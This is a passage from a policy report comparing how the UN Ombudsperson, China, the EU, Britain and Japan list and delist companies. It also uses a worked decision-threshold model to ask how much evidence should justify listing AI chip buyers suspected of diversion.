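The ERC has published no comparable test for companies that reform. If it used the Ombudsperson's test, it would ask whether a company's past diversion of chips, along with everything learned since, still justified the restriction. A company has no state of mind to examine, but the ERC could interview its managers and review its shipping records and server logs, which are harder to fake than interview answers.

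### What the Ombudsperson's record shows

By March 28, 2025, the Office had accepted 112 petitions. Malanjum reported that 105 had completed the procedure, of which 72 (69 percent) succeeded and 33 failed. The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organizations off the list, along with one duplicate entry. The committee removed four more people before their cases were finished, and one petitioner withdrew after the Ombudsperson had submitted a report. Two cases were still open.

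The committee removed another name on June 9, 2025, as announced in the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*. This was probably case 110, the only one before the committee in March. If so, the petition took sixteen months.

These numbers do not show that 69 percent of the list was wrong. People with a good case are more likely to apply than active members of Al-Qaeda, who may also not want to reveal their location to the UN. The test is whether a person should be listed now, so a removal can also follow a listing that was correct when the committee made it. Some of the people removed might also have been removed under the old procedure, though probably later.

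The record shows that governments will accept an outsider's judgment about terrorism listings, even when they have seen the same report and could reject it. It also suggests that the committee's own checks had left many names on the list without a good current reason. The fifteen members could have agreed to remove any of those 72 petitioners at any time.

The success rate has fallen. In February 2018 the United Nations (2018) counted 57 successful petitions out of 74, or 77 percent. Subtracting those from the 2025 totals leaves 31 decisions in the following seven years, of which 15, or 48 percent, were removals.

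The removal rate may have fallen because the strongest petitioners applied in the first few years. Governments may also have prepared newer listings more carefully because they knew that the Ombudsperson might examine them. A lower removal rate would then be a sign of success, but a stricter Ombudsperson would produce the same figures. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the reports on individual cases are confidential.

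The Office has much less experience with companies than with people. Individuals filed 104 of the 112 petitions on their own behalf, organizations filed six, and individuals and organizations filed two jointly. The petitioner had a lawyer in 64 cases.

The Ombudsperson has received an average of seven or eight petitions a year. BIS received about as many each year in the 2010s, though the two lists cover very different parties. Malanjum thought that some listed people did not know they could apply, and that this might explain the small number of cases from Southeast Asia. He raised the issue with several governments there. Some people may not know that they are listed. A fair removal procedure can therefore miss many of the people it should help.

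### Recommendations that governments can reject

The Ombudsperson is not a court and cannot order a removal. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, assessed the Office in a 2012 UN report. He noted that the sanctions system was often criticized for lacking independent judicial review, and proposed making the Ombudsperson's decisions final. The European Court of Justice took a similar view of the Office in its 2013 Kadi judgment.

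The best defense of this arrangement is that the committee has followed every recommendation, at least through 2024. Governments might also be less willing to share intelligence with an Ombudsperson who could overrule them. But this record protects petitioners less securely than a legal right would. Most petitions concern people who matter little to the great powers, and the committee would find it harder to comply if the Ombudsperson recommended removing someone whom a permanent member was determined to keep listed. A similar process for AI chip controls would face that problem much sooner, because it would involve large companies such as Huawei.

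### Access to secret evidence

The Ombudsperson can examine secret evidence only if a government agrees to share it. By March 2025, the Office had made 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information and one special arrangement. Most of the UN's 193 members therefore have no such arrangement, and those that do can still decide what to provide. The Security Council has strongly encouraged governments to make arrangements, but has also confirmed that the Ombudsperson must respect any confidentiality rules they set.

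Cooperation with the Ombudsperson is uneven. In the six months to March 2024, the Ombudsperson made 37 requests for information and received 21 submissions, some of which may have answered earlier requests (United Nations, 2024). In the three cases the committee decided over the following winter, one state never replied, while two of the governments that had proposed the listings sent relevant and detailed information.

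The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to answer, but a government that withholds its best evidence risks losing the listing, because the recommendation depends on the information the Ombudsperson has seen. The European courts put governments in much the same position. The Ombudsperson's procedure is easier for an intelligence service to accept, because one official reads the material under agreed conditions and no court hearing follows.

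The petitioner may never see the evidence. During the dialogue, the Ombudsperson can ask about an accusation only as far as the government that supplied it allows. If a secret informant says that the petitioner attended a meeting in a certain city, the Ombudsperson might be able to ask about travel to that city without mentioning the meeting. A petitioner who had been somewhere else could then produce a passport. But a vague question about past associations would be much harder to answer, even for a petitioner who could prove they weren't at the meeting.

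### What petitioners and the public can read

The petitioner receives the redacted report only after the committee has decided. The report helps with a later petition, but it comes too late to correct a mistake in the current one. Governments that took part in the case get the report before the decision and can respond to it. Until the committee decides, the petitioner's best protection is the dialogue, and how well that works depends on how much the Ombudsperson may disclose.

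The public sees none of the reports, so later petitioners can't learn from earlier cases which evidence of reform was convincing. In September 2024, a government outside the committee suggested publishing the reports on people who had been removed from the list. Malanjum replied that any added openness should not discourage governments and witnesses from providing information in future cases. That concern is serious for reports that name informants or describe intelligence, but it is a less persuasive reason for withholding a short account of the reasoning with the sensitive facts removed.

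Secrecy can also protect the petitioner. The Office keeps petitioners' names confidential during the review unless they ask otherwise, and the UN announces the names of those it removes. Someone whose petition fails therefore avoids further bad publicity. A company that sues over its listing lacks this protection, because the lawsuit draws attention to the accusation.

### Contracts, money and an early resignation

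The Ombudsperson is supposed to take no instructions from any government, but works under a consultant's contract. Malanjum reported that the post had become less secure because the contract depended on approval of the UN budget, and the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the sanctions committee, and did so in Malanjum's case, according to Malay Mail. The governments whose listings the Ombudsperson reviews are therefore consulted on the appointment. Along with other UN members, they also vote on the budget that pays for the post.

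Nobody has shown that short contracts changed an Ombudsperson's recommendation, and the Ombudspersons have recommended many removals that must have displeased someone on the committee. Still, a judge employed on short contracts would look less independent to the losing side. In October 2024, Malanjum met the committee's chair to discuss making the Office more independent.

The UN's shortage of cash has also affected individual cases. In one, the secretariat told Malanjum that there was no money for a trip to see the petitioner, so he had to cancel the interview, a meeting with a character witness and talks with the authorities. The committee allowed two extra months, money became available and he made the trip. Malanjum thought the delay had not made the case unfair, especially as the petitioner had agreed to it, but he warned against treating it as a precedent. A video call would have been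 cheaper, but some governments will discuss sensitive intelligence only in person.

On March 4, 2025, Malanjum submitted his resignation, effective October 1, 2025. UN rules would have let him serve until February 13, 2027, at the latest, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2024). In his report he described the funding problems at length but gave no reason for leaving. He said that the early notice should give the UN enough time to find a successor without a gap. The UN had not yet named one that March. He also told the petitioner whose case he had just accepted how his departure would affect the case.

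A vacancy delays removals because the procedure depends on one person, the Ombudsperson. The Office had no Ombudsperson for almost a year after August 2017. The United Nations (2017) counted 73 completed cases at the start of that gap, and the total was only 74 in February 2018. Staff can still collect documents while the post is empty, but they can't recommend a removal. A petitioner who is ready to be interviewed has to wait, and the sanctions continue. The Office will close on June 17, 2027, unless the Security Council renews its mandate.

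### The UN lists the Ombudsperson does not cover

The Ombudsperson handles only the Al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. People and companies on other UN lists, such as those concerning North Korea or Somalia, still have to use the Focal Point. A shipping company listed over North Korean weapons therefore gets a weaker procedure than a charity listed over Al-Qaeda, even if the evidence against the company is just as doubtful.

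Governments could defend the difference by pointing out that some of the other lists are tools of diplomacy. The Security Council may lift sanctions on a country's officials as part of a peace agreement, whatever those officials have done. An independent reviewer who removed them early could weaken the Council's position in the negotiations. This is a reasonable argument for denying a review to ministers and generals, but it does little to justify denying one to a trader who says the committee has the wrong person.

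The Security Council improved the Focal Point procedure in resolution 2744, which it adopted unanimously on July 19, 2024. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting to Receive Requests* (2024), the resolution directed all the sanctions committees except the Al-Qaeda and Islamic State committee to revise their guidelines, and it also set up an informal working group on general sanctions issues. Under the new procedure, the Focal Point can gather information and deal directly with petitioners rather than just forwarding their letters.

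The resolution did not extend the reversed consensus rule to these lists, so a government can still block a removal even after the Focal Point has collected convincing evidence of a mistake. The United Nations told people seeking removal that the resolution's limited changes would apply only after the Secretary-General had appointed a new Focal Point.

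## Company lists in China, Japan, Britain and the European Union

Other governments name companies that their exporters may not freely supply. A company on an EU or British list can challenge its listing before a judge, who will consider the evidence. China offers some foreign companies a hearing before it lists them, but officials can skip the hearing. Japan publishes its list only to warn exporters to check before supplying the companies on it.

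### China's Unreliable Entity List

China created the Unreliable Entity List in 2019, the year the United States listed Huawei. It did so partly to punish foreign companies that stop normal dealings with Chinese ones, as the law firm Covington explains in *China amends foreign trade law to expand countermeasure toolkit* (2026). An American supplier that drops its Chinese customers to avoid trouble with BIS could therefore end up on China's list.

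The *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), issued by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), set out the listing procedure. A group of central government departments, called the "working mechanism", makes the decisions. It may list a foreign company, organization or person for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for seriously harming a Chinese company by cutting off business with it or discriminating against it. It can ban the listed party from trading with China or investing there, keep its staff out of the country and fine it.

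These rules give a foreign company a chance to speak before the decision, which BIS does not. The working mechanism must announce any investigation it opens, and the company may "state or defend its case". In 2020, MOFCOM cited this right as evidence that the procedure was "transparent and well-regulated".

However, Article 8 lets the working mechanism list a company without an investigation if the facts are "clear". The provisions don't define "clear", so the working mechanism decides for itself whether the facts qualify. A company that thinks officials have misunderstood the facts may have no chance to tell them so. An official Q&A from October 2024, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's MOFCOM*, describes direct listing as one of two regular methods, not as an exception for emergencies.

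China has used both methods. In September 2024 it opened an investigation into PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, over its treatment of products from Xinjiang. It listed PVH the following February, so the company had more than four months to answer.

The working mechanism may also give a listed company a period to correct its conduct, during which the restrictions do not apply. If the company changes its conduct and undoes the consequences before the deadline, the working mechanism must remove it from the list. The ERC never has such a duty, however much a company reforms. But Chinese officials choose whether to offer a correction period. A company that doesn't get one can apply for removal at any time, and the working mechanism then decides "based on actual circumstances", with no deadline and no duty to explain a refusal.

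### The TechInsights listing

TechInsights is a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. It helped reveal how Huawei's AI chips work and that Huawei still relies on foreign components, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). China listed the firm on October 9, 2025, after it published a report on Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip, according to MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025).

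The working mechanism used the direct method. According to a translation in *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025) by CISTEC, a Japanese trade security center, the announcement cites Article 8, sets no correction period and took effect the same day. It bans TechInsights from trading with China and from making new investments there. It also forbids anyone in China to do business with the firm, and in particular to send it data or sensitive information. CISTEC says most earlier listings imposed only the trade and investment bans, and it suspects that China added the data ban with TechInsights in mind.

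The announcement names TechInsights' affiliates individually, including those in Japan, South Korea and the United States, so Chinese companies don't have to trace the firm's ownership. BIS's Affiliates Rule required suppliers to do such tracing.

The reasons are much less precise. China listed 14 organizations that day, most of them defense companies, and MOFCOM gave one explanation for all of them without saying which had done what. It accused them of military and technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. TechInsights can guess that the last accusation refers to it, but not which report or which government China had in mind. PowerAir had the same problem when BIS gave one paragraph of reasons for 16 companies.

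The relevant facts were also probably not "clear". TechInsights would hardly deny that it publishes research on Huawei's chips, but whether selling that research amounts to helping a foreign government is a question of judgment, which a hearing would have helped to answer. The firm also has no guidance on what would count as correction. It might have to withdraw its reports on Huawei, stop buying Chinese chips to study or stop selling to government customers.

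Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, shows the October listings still in force, with no end date. TechInsights can apply to the working mechanism to be removed from the list, but the provisions do not mention an appeal to a court. China also based the listing partly on its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which makes countermeasures under it final.

### China's export control list

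China's export control list is closer in purpose to the Entity List. It restricts sales of dual-use (civilian and military) items to named foreign buyers but does not stop them from selling to China or investing there.

The *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) allows the authorities to list a buyer that breaks the rules on how it may use the goods, uses them for terrorism or "may endanger national security or interest". The last ground is at least as broad as BIS's "significant risk" standard. The *Regulation on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024) sets out the details and leaves the decision to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). Neither text requires MOFCOM to warn the buyer or hear its side before listing it, or to publish its reasons for individual listings.

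Under the regulation, MOFCOM can also list a buyer because another Chinese department has already restricted dealings with it, if MOFCOM considers the buyer a danger to national security and interests. One department's mistake could therefore put a buyer on a second list, much as an error about Dmitry Pumpyansky led the EU to sanction his wife.

MOFCOM also keeps a milder watchlist of buyers that fail to cooperate when officials try to verify how they use Chinese goods. Exporters can still apply to supply a buyer on the watchlist, but they must submit a risk assessment, and MOFCOM is not bound by the usual limit of 45 working days for a decision. MOFCOM may remove a buyer that later cooperates if the check finds no misuse. The watchlist resembles BIS's Unverified List.

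The regulation sets out fairly clearly how a company can get off the export control list. The company must cooperate with investigators, give a truthful account, stop any illegal activity, repair the harm, make commitments and keep them, and no longer meet any of the grounds for listing. BIS has published nothing so specific about reform. MOFCOM may still refuse a company that meets all these conditions, and they fit a guilty company better than an innocent one, because a buyer that MOFCOM has confused with another firm has no illegal activity to stop and no harm to repair.

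The law provides for an administrative appeal against a "decision not to approve". That phrase most naturally refers to refusing an export license, so it is unclear whether a listed buyer can use this appeal. The result of the appeal is final, so even a license applicant who loses cannot then go to court under this provision.

The regulation also affects Chinese companies trying to get off American lists. They may not accept an inspection by a foreign government without MOFCOM's consent, and can be fined up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) if they do. A Chinese data center that wants to prove to BIS that its chips are still in the building would need that consent before letting American officials count them.

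### What the truce with the United States changed

In November 2025, China ended its export control measures against 15 American entities and paused those against 16 others for a year, according to Reuters' *China rolls back, suspends retaliatory measures against some US entities* (2025). China also removed or suspended the measures tied to its Unreliable Entity listings of March and April 2025.

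The suspensions still in force cover those 16 entities and 11 on the Unreliable Entity List. China extended them by two months in November 2026, and they will expire in January 2027 unless it extends them again.

Even a suspended listing can restrict a company. Chinese firms that want to deal with one of the 11 must apply to the working mechanism, which approves the applications it considers eligible, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The 16 are better off, because the license that exporters need to sell them dual-use items is also required for sales to most other foreign buyers.

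Like the American removals made in negotiations, these suspensions give a company little reason to change its conduct. They also do not help TechInsights, a Canadian company that was added to the list months after the companies covered by the suspension.

China has continued to list American companies during the truce. It added ten to its export control list in June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In August it put seven on a separate Countermeasures List, which bars organizations and individuals in China from dealing with them, as the law firm CMS reports in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

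China now also has a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who help carry out foreign laws that it considers an improper use of power beyond a country's borders. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes a translation of the April 2026 regulation behind the list. A listed party can ask officials to suspend, change or cancel the restrictions, for example by showing that it has corrected its conduct. A chip supplier that stopped serving a Chinese customer because of an American rule might have to break that rule to correct its conduct.

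### The EU's list of restricted buyers

The EU has no general equivalent of the Entity List for AI chips, but its sanctions on Russia include a similar list. Annex IV to Regulation 833/2014 names companies that belong to Russia's military industry or support it, including some in mainland China and Hong Kong. European exporters may supply them with dual-use goods and certain advanced technology only under narrow exceptions, such as a health emergency. Listing does not freeze the companies' money in Europe.

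EU member governments decide in the Council which companies to list, and the underlying foreign policy decision must be unanimous. A company gets no warning before it is listed. The annex gives its name, and the introduction to the amending regulation gives general grounds for the whole batch, such as support for Russia's military or help in evading sanctions. These grounds don't identify particular shipments, so a distributor in Shenzhen would have to ask the Council which ones led to its listing.

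The distributor can sue in the General Court, usually within about two months, as Euro Asia Cargo did. The Council might object that an export restriction binds only European sellers, so it does not directly affect a foreign buyer. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Venezuela v Council* (2021), holding that a ban on selling Venezuela equipment it might use for repression directly affected the country because it stopped Venezuela from obtaining the goods. American courts have not yet settled the same question for companies on the Entity List.

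In *Rosneft* (2017), the Court of Justice confirmed that EU courts can review measures against companies named under the Russia sanctions. It upheld the restrictions on Rosneft, a Russian oil company, and left the Council broad discretion over which restrictions to impose. Judges review the facts more strictly. Under the *Kadi* judgment of 2013, those facts need a solid basis. The distributor would therefore have a stronger case arguing that it never shipped the goods than arguing that the restriction is too harsh.

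If a company wins its case, the court annuls its listing. The company can also ask the Council to remove it from the list, though Regulation 833/2014 does not set out a petition procedure like BIS's. The member governments have generally renewed these sanctions for six months at a time, so they can reconsider them regularly, but they renew the regime as a whole and need not reexamine each company.

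### Britain and the Shvidler judgment

Britain's main public list of named companies is a sanctions list under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. It usually freezes a company's assets, so it is harsher than the Entity List. Ministers have used it against Chinese electronics suppliers that they accuse of helping Russia's military.

A British minister may list a company on "reasonable grounds to suspect" that it is involved in the conduct the sanctions target. The company learns of the listing afterwards and receives a brief statement of reasons, which may omit sensitive information. It can then ask the minister to remove it from the list. If the minister refuses, the company, British or not, can apply to the High Court, which reviews the decision on the ordinary principles of British administrative law. A second request to the minister must raise something significant and new.

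British judges have been reluctant to overrule ministers. In 2023 the High Court rejected a challenge by Synesis, a Belarusian developer of video surveillance software. The court asked whether the minister had reasonable grounds for suspicion, a much easier test for the government than proving what Synesis had done.

The leading case is *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen born in the Soviet Union, was a long-standing associate of Roman Abramovich and had been a director of Evraz, a steel and mining company with large operations in Russia. Britain froze his assets in March 2022. In the Supreme Court, the parties mainly argued about whether the freeze was a proportionate interference with his rights to property and private life.

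The court ruled against Shvidler by four votes to one. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves whether a listing is proportionate, but must give great weight to the minister's view of what will work in foreign policy. It reasoned that ministers know more about foreign policy and answer to Parliament for it. The government also did not have to show that freezing one man's assets would change Russia's behavior, because sanctions work through their combined effect.

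Lord Leggatt dissented. He thought the government had not shown a good enough connection between Shvidler's assets and the war to justify taking away his control over everything he owned. This is a serious objection, because if a court counts only the combined effect of a sanctions program, almost any individual listing will seem worthwhile, however little it adds.

The judgment would make it hard for a chip company to argue that its listing does too little good to justify the damage. The judgment matters less if the minister has listed the wrong company or misread a document, because expertise in foreign policy is no reason for courts to defer to a minister on a misread percentage like the one in the Pentagon's file on WuXi AppTec.

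### Japan's warning list and Taiwan's permit list

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) publishes an End User List of foreign organizations that may be involved in weapons programs, mainly for weapons of mass destruction. The list does not ban sales, but an exporter has to check whether its goods could contribute to the kind of weapon noted in the buyer's entry. If they clearly will not, it can ship them without a special license. Otherwise it must apply to METI for one.

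Suppose METI lists a university over concerns about biological weapons. A company selling it laboratory fermenters would need to examine the order closely, while one selling it office chairs could probably go ahead. This restriction is narrower than a license requirement for everything, so a mistaken entry should do less harm.

The harm to a listed company depends on how exporters react. Japanese suppliers, like American ones, may well avoid a customer that their own government has publicly linked to weapons, even where the law doesn't require it. The customer has little to rebut, because its entry gives a type of weapon but doesn't say what the customer did. It may also struggle to sue, because Japanese courts generally cancel only official acts that directly determine someone's legal rights or duties, and a list that warns exporters may not qualify. METI revises the list from time to time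 but has no formal removal procedure comparable to BIS's.

Taiwan's list works more like the American one. In June 2025, Taiwan's trade administration added about 600 names, including Huawei and SMIC, to a list of buyers that exporters need a permit to supply with strategic high-tech goods. It justified all the additions on general grounds of arms proliferation and national security.

### How the procedures compare

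| List | Notice before listing | Reasons | Outside review | Way off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | None | Short, often shared by a group | Courts, only for extreme errors or constitutional claims | Petition and unanimous ERC vote |
| China: Unreliable Entity List | Only if officials open an investigation | Short, sometimes shared by a group | None in the provisions | Correction by a set deadline, or application |
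| China: export control list | None required | None required | None clearly available | Application after meeting set conditions |
| EU: Annex IV | None | General grounds for the batch | EU courts | Council decision or court annulment |
| Britain: sanctions list | None | Brief individual statement | High Court, after a request to the minister | Request to the minister, then court |
| Japan: End User List | None | Type of weapon only | Doubtful | METI's own revisions |

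## How much evidence a listing should need and how secret evidence can be tested

Most governments can list a company on less evidence than a civil court needs to order someone to pay a debt. Whether that is too little depends on how much harm a wrongful listing does compared with failing to list a company that diverts chips. It also depends on how well someone has tested the evidence, some of which the company may never see.

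### From suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before officials may act. The lowest standard in common use is suspicion based on particular facts, which police need to stop someone. Reasonable cause to believe generally requires somewhat stronger evidence. An ordinary civil claim must be shown to be more likely true than not. The "clear and convincing" standard requires evidence that a claim is highly probable, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

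*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) gives illustrative probabilities for the three highest standards. Courts rarely give figures, and the two lowest standards have no agreed figures.

| Standard of proof | Rough probability | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion based on facts | Below 50 percent | British sanctions list; EU lists |
| Reasonable cause to believe | Usually below 50 percent | US Entity List |
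| More likely than not | Over 50 percent | Ordinary civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75 percent | Removal from the US forced-labor list |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90 to 95 percent | Criminal trials |

The UN Ombudsperson's test of a "reasonable and credible basis" probably belongs near the second row. Section 1260H sets no standard of proof for the Pentagon.

The Entity List test is weaker than its place in the table suggests, because officials need only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a "significant risk". Suppose reasonable cause means a 30 percent chance that the company is risky, a risky company has a 25 percent chance of diverting chips, and any other company has no chance of doing so. BIS could then list a company with only a 7.5 percent chance of diverting chips (0.30 × 0.25).

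The test does not set a minimum quality for the facts either. When BIS wrote it in 2008, a former government employee who had worked on license reviews commented that much intelligence was poor or outdated. The commenter wanted BIS to rely only on intelligence certified by the Director of National Intelligence, and asked whether it would be no more than two years old. BIS refused because such limits might exclude reliable information, and left the ERC to judge reliability case by case. The objection is fair against a fixed age limit, but BIS's approach lets the committee making the accusation also decide whether its sources are good enough.

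### Why proof and review are different questions

The standard of review is how closely a judge checks the officials' decision. Suppose officials must be more than 50 percent sure that a company meets the listing criteria before they list it. A deferential judge who is only 30 percent sure may still uphold the listing if a sensible official could have been more than 50 percent sure on the same evidence.

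A low standard of proof with close review can therefore protect a company better than a high standard that nobody enforces. EU judges review listings closely, but American courts do not do the same for Entity List decisions, which is why Pagano emphasizes BIS's internal checks so heavily.

A recent American case shows how the two standards get confused and how the burden of proof can change after a listing. The United States keeps a separate list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Customs officers presume that listed companies' goods were made with forced labor and block their import. International Trade Today's *Trade Court Says US Only Needs Reasonable Cause to Add to UFLPA* (2024) describes a ruling against the printer company Ninestar, which held that a government task force needs only reasonable cause to add a company to the list.

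The task force added Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, to its list in 2023. The task force relied on a county government's 2017 social media announcement about a transfer of workers, and on a university report that cited the same announcement. Camel asked to come off the list and sent affidavits, employee lists and corporate records, but the task force refused to remove it.

In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America* (2026), Judge Wang of the U.S. Court of International Trade wrote that both sides had at times treated the burden of proof and the standard of review as interchangeable. She held that a company seeking removal must show by clear and convincing evidence that it does not meet the criteria for listing. Neither side had proposed that standard. Wang took it from the forced-labor statute, which requires the same proof from an importer who wants to bring in a single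 shipment. She sent the case back to the task force and left Camel on the list.

The numerical change may be smaller than it looks. If reasonable cause means a 25 percent chance of guilt, a company that lowers the chance below 25 percent has also shown that it is more than 75 percent likely to be innocent. The more important change is that gaps in the evidence now count against the company. Wang cited BIS's removal procedure as another example of putting the burden on the company, but ECRA contains no similar "clear and convincing" provision, so the ruling does not settle how strong a petition to the ERC must be.

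### Comparing the two kinds of mistake

Officials could work out how sure they need to be by weighing the harm from each of the two possible mistakes, rather than by choosing a standard of proof by name. Let *p* be the probability that a company will divert chips, *W* the harm from listing it wrongly, and *M* the harm from not listing it if it is a diverter.

If the government lists the company, it makes a mistake only if the company is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the government does not list it, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Listing is the better choice when

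*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*W* + *M*) > *W*, so the government should list the company when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Kaplow derives an equivalent rule for decisions that control future conduct, such as approving a drug or licensing a nuclear power plant. Under this rule, a "more likely than not" standard is right only if a wrongful listing and a missed diverter are equally bad. A 90 percent standard makes sense if a wrongful listing is nine times as bad.

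*M* should include only the harm that the listing would prevent. If the company could easily buy similar chips from a seller outside the reach of US rules, *M* is small even if the company is dangerous. One commenter asked BIS in 2008 to treat the availability of foreign goods as a key factor. BIS replied that the ERC could consider it under the rule but did not have to.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 chip buyers divert chips. Officials notice a warning sign, such as servers missing from the address on the invoice, that appears at 80 percent of diverters and 10 percent of honest companies.

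Of the 50 companies that divert chips, 40 show the sign, as do 95 of the 950 honest companies. A company that shows the sign therefore has about a 30 percent chance (40 in 135) of being a diverter. The sign is strong evidence, but most of the companies that show it are honest.

If *W* is 10 and *M* is 90, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent, and the government should list the company. The expected loss is about 7 from listing it and about 27 from not listing it. Even so, about 70 percent of the companies listed on this evidence would be innocent. A government that lists companies on this reasoning should expect many mistakes and has a strong reason to look for them afterwards.

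Suppose the company stays on the list for three years. It loses its customers and its data center lease, and *W* rises to 60. If *M* is still 90, the threshold rises to 40 percent, and evidence that justified the listing at first no longer does. But if *M* has also grown sixfold, to 540, the threshold is still 10 percent.

| Situation | *W* | *M* | Threshold | Probability | Keep the listing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
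| At first | 10 | 90 | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| Three years later, only *W* has grown | 60 | 90 | 40% | 30% | No |
| Three years later, both have grown | 60 | 540 | 10% | 30% | Yes |

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes the same point about criminal trials. High stakes alone do not justify the high criminal standard, although people often cite them in its defense, because higher stakes make acquitting a guilty person worse as well as convicting an innocent one. If both harms grow by the same factor, their relative size does not change.

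### Which costs grow with time

Officials would have to look at future harm to decide which of the last two rows describes a real company. Delisting a company cannot restore three years of lost sales, so *W* should measure the harm that another year on the list would do. That harm may be growing if the company has used up its spare parts and is about to close, or shrinking if it has already lost its American business for good and found other suppliers. The company's accounts and letters from its suppliers would help officials tell which is happening.

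*M* may fall if the company's smuggling contacts have moved to other firms, or if the company can now buy good chips elsewhere. It may rise if newer American chips are much more useful to a military than those on sale when BIS listed the company. Officials know more about these questions than the company does, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide that part of the evidence.

The probability that a company is a diverter can also change. Suppose honest companies pass a careful inspection 90 percent of the time and diverters pass 30 percent of the time. If the company in the example passes, its probability of being a diverter falls from 30 percent to about 12 percent. It should come off the list if the threshold is 40 percent, but not if it is 10 percent. A second clean inspection, if it were independent of the first, would bring the probability below 5 percent.

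The calculation gives no reason to demand more certainty at removal than at listing, because the threshold is the same if the harms from a wrong decision are the same. A government that wants a stricter test for removal has to explain what has become more dangerous since the listing.

### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all buyers that divert chips, and nobody knows that figure for AI chips. In the example, a base rate of 1 percent would lower the probability that the company diverts chips to about 7.5 percent, and the government should leave the company alone. A base rate of 20 percent would raise the probability to 67 percent.

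Taken literally, the rule can also justify listing companies without any evidence about them. If 12 percent of the chip buyers in a city were diverters and the threshold were 10 percent, the rule would require the government to list every buyer there. The requirement of "specific and articulable facts" prevents this, because a company's location does not show what it has done. A country-wide license requirement is a more honest way to address such a risk, since it can be imposed without accusing any company.

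The officials who estimate *M* and *W* also have a reason to favor listing. The public may blame them for missing a diverter, but a wrongly listed company in Singapore has little influence in Washington. They may therefore overestimate *M* and pay little attention to *W*.

Listings also affect companies that are not on the list. Kaplow notes that taking away a license often both punishes past misconduct and prevents future harm, so it can influence how others behave. A listing may deter other smugglers, which is a reason to list companies more readily. But it may also scare suppliers away from honest customers, as Crosignani and colleagues found, and officials should count that loss too.

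For these reasons, the formula is better for checking an argument than for deciding a case. To use it, officials who want to list a company on weak evidence must explain why missing a diverter would be so much worse than harming an honest firm.

### A shell company and an honest reseller

The government can list a company for what it has done, what it might do, or what it can make and who controls it. Past conduct is the easiest ground for a company to dispute because it concerns particular events. A prediction of risk also depends on past events, but the company has to dispute what officials infer from them.

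A newly registered shell company has no past conduct to examine, so officials may know only its address, directors and where its money came from. If it has no staff or real customers, a wrongful listing does little harm. With *W* at 1 and *M* at 90, the threshold is about 1 percent. But smugglers can replace a shell within days, so listing it may prevent much less harm. If *M* is only 9, the threshold returns to 10 percent.

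A real start-up can look like a shell company because it too may have a new website, a rented address and a large first order for chips. A listing could destroy it. Officials can tell the two apart with little effort by asking to see the company's premises and customer contracts. If the founder can show neither, that is stronger evidence of a shell than a recent registration date.

A harder case is an honest reseller that checks its customers properly but sells chips to one that lies and sends them to a military laboratory barred from receiving them. If listing is meant purely to prevent diversion, the reseller's innocence matters only if it makes another diversion less likely.

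BIS can also prevent that by listing the dishonest customer. Listing the reseller as well would then prevent only whatever the reseller might let through to other customers. If that reduces *M* from 90 to 8 while *W* remains 10, the threshold rises from 10 to 56 percent. The important evidence is then whether the reseller ignored obvious warnings and how it reacted when it learned the truth. The United States reportedly took roughly this course with TSMC, restricting some of its shipments but listing only its customer, Sophgo.

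### Companies listed for what they can do

Some companies are listed because of their technology or their ties to a state. A Chinese firm that designs advanced AI chips usually says so on its website, so neither side needs to prove it. Officials may fear that the firm's chips will strengthen the Chinese military, even if the firm obeys every applicable law.

Defenders of such listings argue that the government need not prove any wrongdoing. Nobody has a right to buy American chips, and a country can refuse to strengthen a rival without accusing the buyer of anything. The United States already does this with its country and headquarters rules. Waiting for misconduct could also defeat the purpose, because a company that has honestly served civilian customers for years could start working for the military as soon as its government ordered it to. BIS took a similar position in 2008, when it declined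 to protect companies that comply with their own countries' laws, saying that this would undermine the purpose of the controls.

This is a good argument against requiring proof of misconduct, but the government still has to get its facts right. A listing for state ties is a mistake if the state doesn't own the shares, as the Pentagon's error about WuXi AppTec showed. Ownership and products are often matters of public record, so requiring officials to show that these facts are more likely true than not wouldn't burden them much. Whether the facts make the company dangerous is a separate judgment, and courts have good reason to defer to the government on it.

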